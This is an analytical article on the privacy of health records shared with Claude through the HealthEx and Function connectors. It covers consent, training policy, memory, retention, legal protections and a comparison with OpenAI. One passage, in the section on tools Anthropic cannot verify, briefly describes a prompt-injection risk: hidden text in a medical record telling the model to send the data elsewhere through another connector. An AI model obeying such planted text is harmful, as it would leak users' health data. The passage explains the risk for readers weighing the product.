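Companies other than Anthropic help enforce the opt-in. Apple requires every app to ask permission before reading health data, explain the reason for the request and have a privacy policy. TEFCA has a similar rule for records. Flexpa's *Privacy & Security Notice* says TEFCA requires the company to get users' documented consent before they first use Individual Access Services. HealthEx is an approved TEFCA vendor, so the same rule should apply when it gets records through TEFCA.

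The user's choice of what to share is well protected, because Claude can't read a category that HealthEx withholds. But that choice covers only the connection, not what the user types or uploads. A shared category can also reveal a hidden one. For example, a man who hides his diagnoses but shares his medications may still disclose that he has HIV, because few people without it take a full course of HIV drugs.

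Anthropic explains in its connector terms that it deletes the pass when the user disconnects, and that the user can also revoke access from the other company's settings. Both steps stop future access, but neither removes results that Claude has already put into a chat.

The training promise is harder to check, because it concerns what Anthropic does with the data after they arrive.

### What the health data policy permits

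Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* supplements its main privacy policy for residents of Washington and of states with similar laws. Anthropic added it on January 12, 2026, the day after the launch announcement, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. It covers diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, vital signs, genetic data, locations that could show someone seeking care, and anything from which a company could infer such facts.

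In the supplement, Anthropic gives itself three uses for these data:

1. connecting the health app so that the user can discuss the data with Claude
2. preventing fraud and abuse, protecting rights and meeting legal obligations
3. "in an aggregated form, to help us develop, test and improve our services"

The third use can be consistent with the promise not to train. Suppose Anthropic counts 100,000 conversations that used HealthEx and finds that the lab results tool returned nothing in 9% of them. Engineers could use that figure to fix the tool without training a model on the text of the conversations or the health data in them.

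Washington's My Health My Data Act probably explains the wording. The act requires consent to collect or use health data beyond what is necessary to provide the service a person asked for. Improving a product goes beyond that, but the act doesn't cover data that no one can reasonably link to a person.

Two gaps remain. Anthropic doesn't define "aggregated" in the supplement, and a total can identify someone if the group is small enough, such as the only two people in a county with a rare disease. The main privacy policy is also broader than the supplement. In the version in force since July 8, 2026, which ConductAtlas compares with the January version, Anthropic lists training AI models among its uses for aggregated or de-identified data. The supplement prevails if the two conflict, but it's unclear whether they do, because the supplement doesn't mention training.

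The risk from true aggregates is small, since a model can learn little about a person from a table of totals. De-identified transcripts would pose a greater risk, and the supplement doesn't list them as a permitted use. But a subscriber in a state without a consumer health data law can't rely on the supplement. For that person, the promise not to train comes from the launch announcement and Anthropic's help pages.

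### The record and the conversation about it

Under the July policy, data that Claude retrieves from a connected service become part of the user's "Inputs", and Anthropic may train on Inputs and Outputs unless the user opts out. Those clauses alone would cover lab results, but Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes raw content from connectors, except for data "directly copied into your conversation with Claude".

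Take the earlier example of a user who asks whether their cholesterol has changed. If the user has left the model improvement setting on, the rules seem to apply as follows:

| Part of the conversation | Could Anthropic train on it? |
|---|---|
| HealthEx's reply with three LDL values | No, because it is raw connector content |
| Claude's answer, "Your LDL fell from 142 to 97" | Unclear |
| The user's reply, "I stopped the statin because my legs hurt" | Probably |
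| A lab report the user uploads | Probably |

It is unclear whether Claude's answer is protected, because it repeats values from the connected records in a new sentence and Anthropic doesn't explain whether that counts as copying. The launch promise would protect the answer, and perhaps the user's reply, if "health data" means any information about a user's health. Under a narrower reading, the promise would protect only what comes through the connection.

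Other companies contradict each other about the rule. GUVI, an online education company, says connecting HealthEx automatically turns off training for those conversations. NiaHealth, which offers its own health connector, warns that ChatGPT or Claude may train on conversations and shared health information, depending on the user's settings. Anthropic's training pages don't mention an automatic opt-out, so NiaHealth's warning is safer to follow.

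Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about whether it trains on consumer data by default. Under its connector terms, training on this data "requires explicit opt-in", but under its privacy policy the user has to opt out. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) documents the change from opt-in to opt-out in August 2025, so the connector terms may be out of date. Anyone connecting a medical record should check the training setting and not assume it is off.

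After a user turns it off, Anthropic may still use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, including to train the models its safety team uses. It may also use conversations that the user rates with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but without the raw connector content.

*How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that when users allow training, Anthropic separates their chats from their account identity and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Someone who has typed their employer, town and an unusual diagnosis could still be identified without their email address, so the filtering matters more than the separation. Anthropic doesn't publish how often the filtering misses sensitive data.

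### Does Claude remember health data?

In January, HLTH, a health conference company, wrote that Claude does not keep HealthEx data in long-term memory, and Neowin extended this to "health-related conversations". The claim probably came from a press release in which HealthEx made it only about connected data. Anthropic promised nothing about memory in its own announcement.

Claude doesn't save health topics to memory unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics, which Anthropic introduced on August 25 and explained in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The first time Claude declines to save such a topic, it shows a notice from which the user can turn the setting on. Once the setting is on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. Turning the setting off again removes the sensitive memories.

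Chat search can also bring health data back, even without memory. It lets paid subscribers have Claude search their past chats, and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that it is on by default. If a woman discussed a miscarriage with Claude in March, Claude could find that chat in June when she asks it to look up something related. For someone who shares an account or a screen, this may matter more than whether their chats are used for training.

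Once Claude has used a linked bank account in a chat, it is designed not to save anything from that chat to memory or search it later. Anthropic lists no such exception for chats that used health records. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, assumed one when it credited Claude with "compartmentalized storage", but Anthropic describes search as covering all chats outside projects.

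Claude doesn't save an incognito chat to memory or find it in later searches, and Anthropic doesn't use it to improve models. Anthropic still keeps the chat for 30 days by default, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*. Turning memory off for a single chat offers less protection, because Claude can still find that chat in a search.

### What deletion removes

A user who wants their health data gone has to do several separate things:

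| Action | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect HealthEx in Claude | Claude's access | Old chats, saved memories and HealthEx's copy |
| Delete a chat | The chat, from the history at once and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days | Memories Claude made from it |
| Turn off sensitive topics | Saved health memories | Old chats |
| Turn off model improvement | Use in future training | Anything in models already trained or in training |

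The 30 days begin when the user deletes the chat. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives no automatic expiry date for ordinary chats, so a conversation about a biopsy could stay in the history for years.

Anthropic keeps some data for longer. If the user allows training, it may keep de-identified chats for up to five years. It also keeps feedback for five years. When its automated systems flag a chat as violating the usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. The systems could plausibly flag a health conversation by mistake, for example if a worried parent asks how many of a child's pills would be fatal. Anthropic may also keep chats to comply with the law or resolve a dispute.

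Using a connector can create another copy of the health data, because Anthropic logs Claude's requests to the tool and the results it returns. These logs may therefore hold raw lab values as well as the chat. The connector terms don't set a separate retention period for them.

### Who else can see the data

Anthropic describes strict limits on staff access only for the vault that holds the digital passes. Software retrieves the passes when a user asks a question, and Anthropic restricts and records any access by employees. These limits protect the passes that give access to a record at HealthEx, but they don't determine which employees can read a lab result once it is in a chat.

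Anthropic's pages are less specific about chats. Safety staff may analyze flagged conversations. Anthropic separates flagged text from the user's identity but may reconnect the two to enforce its rules. In *The health AI agent rush* (2026), Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared five consumer health products, including Claude, and found that the companies behind four of them described limits on staff access vaguely or not at all.

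Courts and governments can also demand data. The January version of Anthropic's privacy policy said the company might disclose personal data in response to regulators' requests or to assist in investigations. Since July, the policy has named law enforcement and allowed disclosure when Anthropic has a "good-faith belief" that it is reasonably necessary for one of several purposes, such as obeying the law or preventing serious harm. The new text gives Anthropic room for judgment, but it also refers to an "enforceable" government request, where the old one mentioned only requests.

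A chat with Claude may have less protection in court than a conversation with a lawyer or doctor. In February 2026, the US Justice Department argued that conversations with Claude don't carry attorney-client privilege, partly because of Anthropic's data practices, PPC Land reported. Many states also protect what patients tell their doctors, but that privilege may not cover what they tell Claude, which isn't a doctor. Hospital records aren't fully protected either, because HIPAA lets hospitals release them under a court order.

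### One cholesterol result, from hospital to chat

Consider again the 59-year-old woman whose LDL cholesterol was 162 in November 2026, and suppose she lives in Seattle. Her result passes through three organizations, and the law changes on the way:

| Who holds the result | HIPAA | FTC breach rule | Washington's act | Main contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Yes | No | No, it exempts HIPAA data | None needed |
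| HealthEx | Usually no | Very likely | Yes | HealthEx's terms and TEFCA's rules |
| Anthropic | No | Possibly | Yes | Anthropic's terms and privacy policies |

At the hospital, HIPAA limits who can see the result, though the hospital can use it for treatment, billing and running its business without asking her. HIPAA also gives her a right to a copy, which she can have the hospital send to an app. The hospital generally can't refuse on the grounds that it distrusts the app's privacy practices.

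HIPAA normally stops applying to the copy of a patient's records when HealthEx receives it, because HealthEx is acting for the patient and not for the hospital. If a hospital hired HealthEx to offer the service to its patients, HealthEx could be the hospital's contractor and HIPAA could still apply. HealthEx invites health organizations to do this.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a Health Breach Notification Rule for companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. HealthEx's product closely fits the rule's definition of a personal health record, which is an electronic record that can draw on several sources and is managed mainly for the individual. After a breach, the company must notify the people affected within 60 days and must also notify the FTC. Breaches include unauthorized disclosures by the company itself as well as theft by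 hackers. The rule doesn't limit what data HealthEx may collect or how long it may keep it.

When Claude retrieves the result, Anthropic receives it under a consumer subscription with no HIPAA contract. Epstein Becker Green says the FTC's breach rule "may" protect users of such products. There is a reasonable case for applying the rule to Claude, since Claude can combine HealthEx and Apple Health data for one person, but Anthropic could argue that it sells a general assistant, not a health record. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, applies either way.

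Washington's act gives the woman more protection. She can ask Anthropic what health data it has collected about her, have it deleted and withdraw her consent. She can also sue under the state's consumer protection law if the company violates the act. Nevada has a similar law but doesn't let individuals sue under it. In a state with neither a health data law nor a general privacy law, she would rely on Anthropic's promises, her contract and the FTC.

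### Tools that Anthropic cannot verify

Anthropic warns that it can't verify HealthEx's tools. This is because the tools run on HealthEx's server, so HealthEx can change what `get_lab_results` returns without changing anything at Anthropic. A listing in the directory is therefore weaker assurance than it may seem.

A faulty tool could return another patient's result or send more of the record than is needed to answer the question. A record could also contain text written to manipulate Claude, such as a hidden instruction to send the data elsewhere through another connector. This attack, called prompt injection, is a danger for any AI system that reads outside text, and the risk grows with each connector that can send data.

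Under the July policy, Claude may also send a user's Inputs and Outputs to the connector's operator, which handles them under its own privacy policy. If a woman asks whether her record mentions an abortion, Claude might call `search_health_data` with that word, and HealthEx would learn what she was looking for even if the search found nothing.

Claude normally requests the permissions that a connector lists as necessary. If the connector lists none, Claude requests those that the connector's sign-in server publishes. Anthropic acknowledges that these may go beyond what the connector needs.

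For now, HealthEx's named tools only retrieve data. The company plans to let people book appointments and refill prescriptions, so mistakes could then have effects outside the chat. Anthropic requires medical connectors to get the user's explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action.

HealthEx and Function hold their copies under their own terms, which Anthropic tells users to review before connecting. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for what the companies do. HealthEx has publicly promised that users can control Claude's access by category and turn it off, but users also need to know whether HealthEx itself deletes its merged record when they close their account and whether it shares de-identified data with anyone.

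Function sells tests as well as storing results, which raises the further question of whether HIPAA covers it as a health care provider. HIPAA covers providers only if they conduct certain transactions electronically, such as billing insurers, and Function charges its members directly. HIPAA may cover the laboratory that analyzes the blood but not Function's own copy of the results. Members can check Function's privacy notices for a plain statement of whether HIPAA applies.

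The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, has long warned about such terms. Its *Consumer Tips* says that people who use a health record service outside HIPAA may consent to more than they realize, including the use of their data for marketing. Its *Personal Health Records* adds that even a cautious person may be unable to evaluate a company's policy.

### How OpenAI's promise changed

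When ChatGPT Health was a separate space, OpenAI promised in *What is ChatGPT Health* not to train its foundation models on health chats, files or memories. It has since moved health into ordinary conversations. The *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, still rules out using data synced from connected accounts for training or ad targeting. But it now allows OpenAI to train on conversations that refer to those data, and on content derived from them, depending on the user's settings.

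OpenAI's current rule on training is less protective than its old one but clearer than Anthropic's. A ChatGPT user can tell that an answer repeating their LDL cholesterol may go into training unless they turn the setting off. Claude users have to work this out from an announcement, a privacy policy and a help page. Claude's memory default is more protective, because ChatGPT can create memories from health conversations whenever a user has memory enabled.

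### Can anyone enforce these promises?

Critics argue that a company's promise is a poor substitute for a health privacy law. Epstein Becker Green calls the protections in Claude and ChatGPT "voluntary and contractual". Christakis adds that each company controls its own rules, that none has submitted its security to independent verification, and that a promise not to train on the data doesn't rule out learning from it in other ways. He also doubts that companies will keep the commitments they make while winning users' trust once they need more revenue.

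Both companies' histories support his last point. OpenAI narrowed its training promise within a year, and Anthropic moved from opt-in to opt-out in 2025. Anthropic announced its change in advance, though, and has kept other commitments. In its summary of the July revision, it repeated that it doesn't sell users' data and that Claude has no ads.

The promises are at least partly enforceable. In 2023, the FTC accused GoodRx, a drug discount company, of sharing users' health information with Facebook, Google and others after promising not to. GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Anthropic has also told the companies behind its connectors that its terms give it no right to train on data from their servers, so HealthEx might have a complaint too if Anthropic did so.

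Detecting a violation is the harder problem. Outside researchers could see GoodRx's website sending data to advertisers, but nobody outside Anthropic can see what goes into a training run. A violation would probably come to light only through a whistleblower, a lawsuit or an audit.

Advocates of patient control reply that critics overrate HIPAA's protections. HIE of One, a project that builds software for patient-controlled records, argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that organizations often misuse HIPAA to protect profits rather than patients. It notes that they typically use patients' data for treatment, payment and operations without consent. HIPAA also gives patients no right to sue over a violation, so the woman in Seattle can sue Anthropic under Washington's act but can't sue her hospital under HIPAA.

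These advocates also stress what people lose if they can't use their own records. Michael Downs, an early user quoted in HealthEx's press release, had quadruple bypass surgery and said the connector helped him go into follow-up appointments informed. A testimonial chosen by the company is weak evidence of benefit, but Downs had the right to decide whether to share his records. Christakis accepts much of this argument. He sees a real case for using a person's history, because advice that ignores their drugs or allergies can do harm, and he wants better rules instead of a ban.

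The two sides are closer than they seem, because people can have a right to send their records to Claude without having to trust Anthropic blindly. Christakis proposes a "sealed mode" for sensitive conversations, with no training, no ads, separate memory, strict limits on retention, minimal staff review and encryption strong enough to limit the company's own access. Claude already has no ads and keeps health information out of memory by default. Anthropic could also stop Claude from searching old chats that used health records, as it does for bank accounts, and state plainly that it won't train on answers that repeat connected data. The encryption Christakis proposes would be much harder to provide, because Claude has to read a lab result to explain it.
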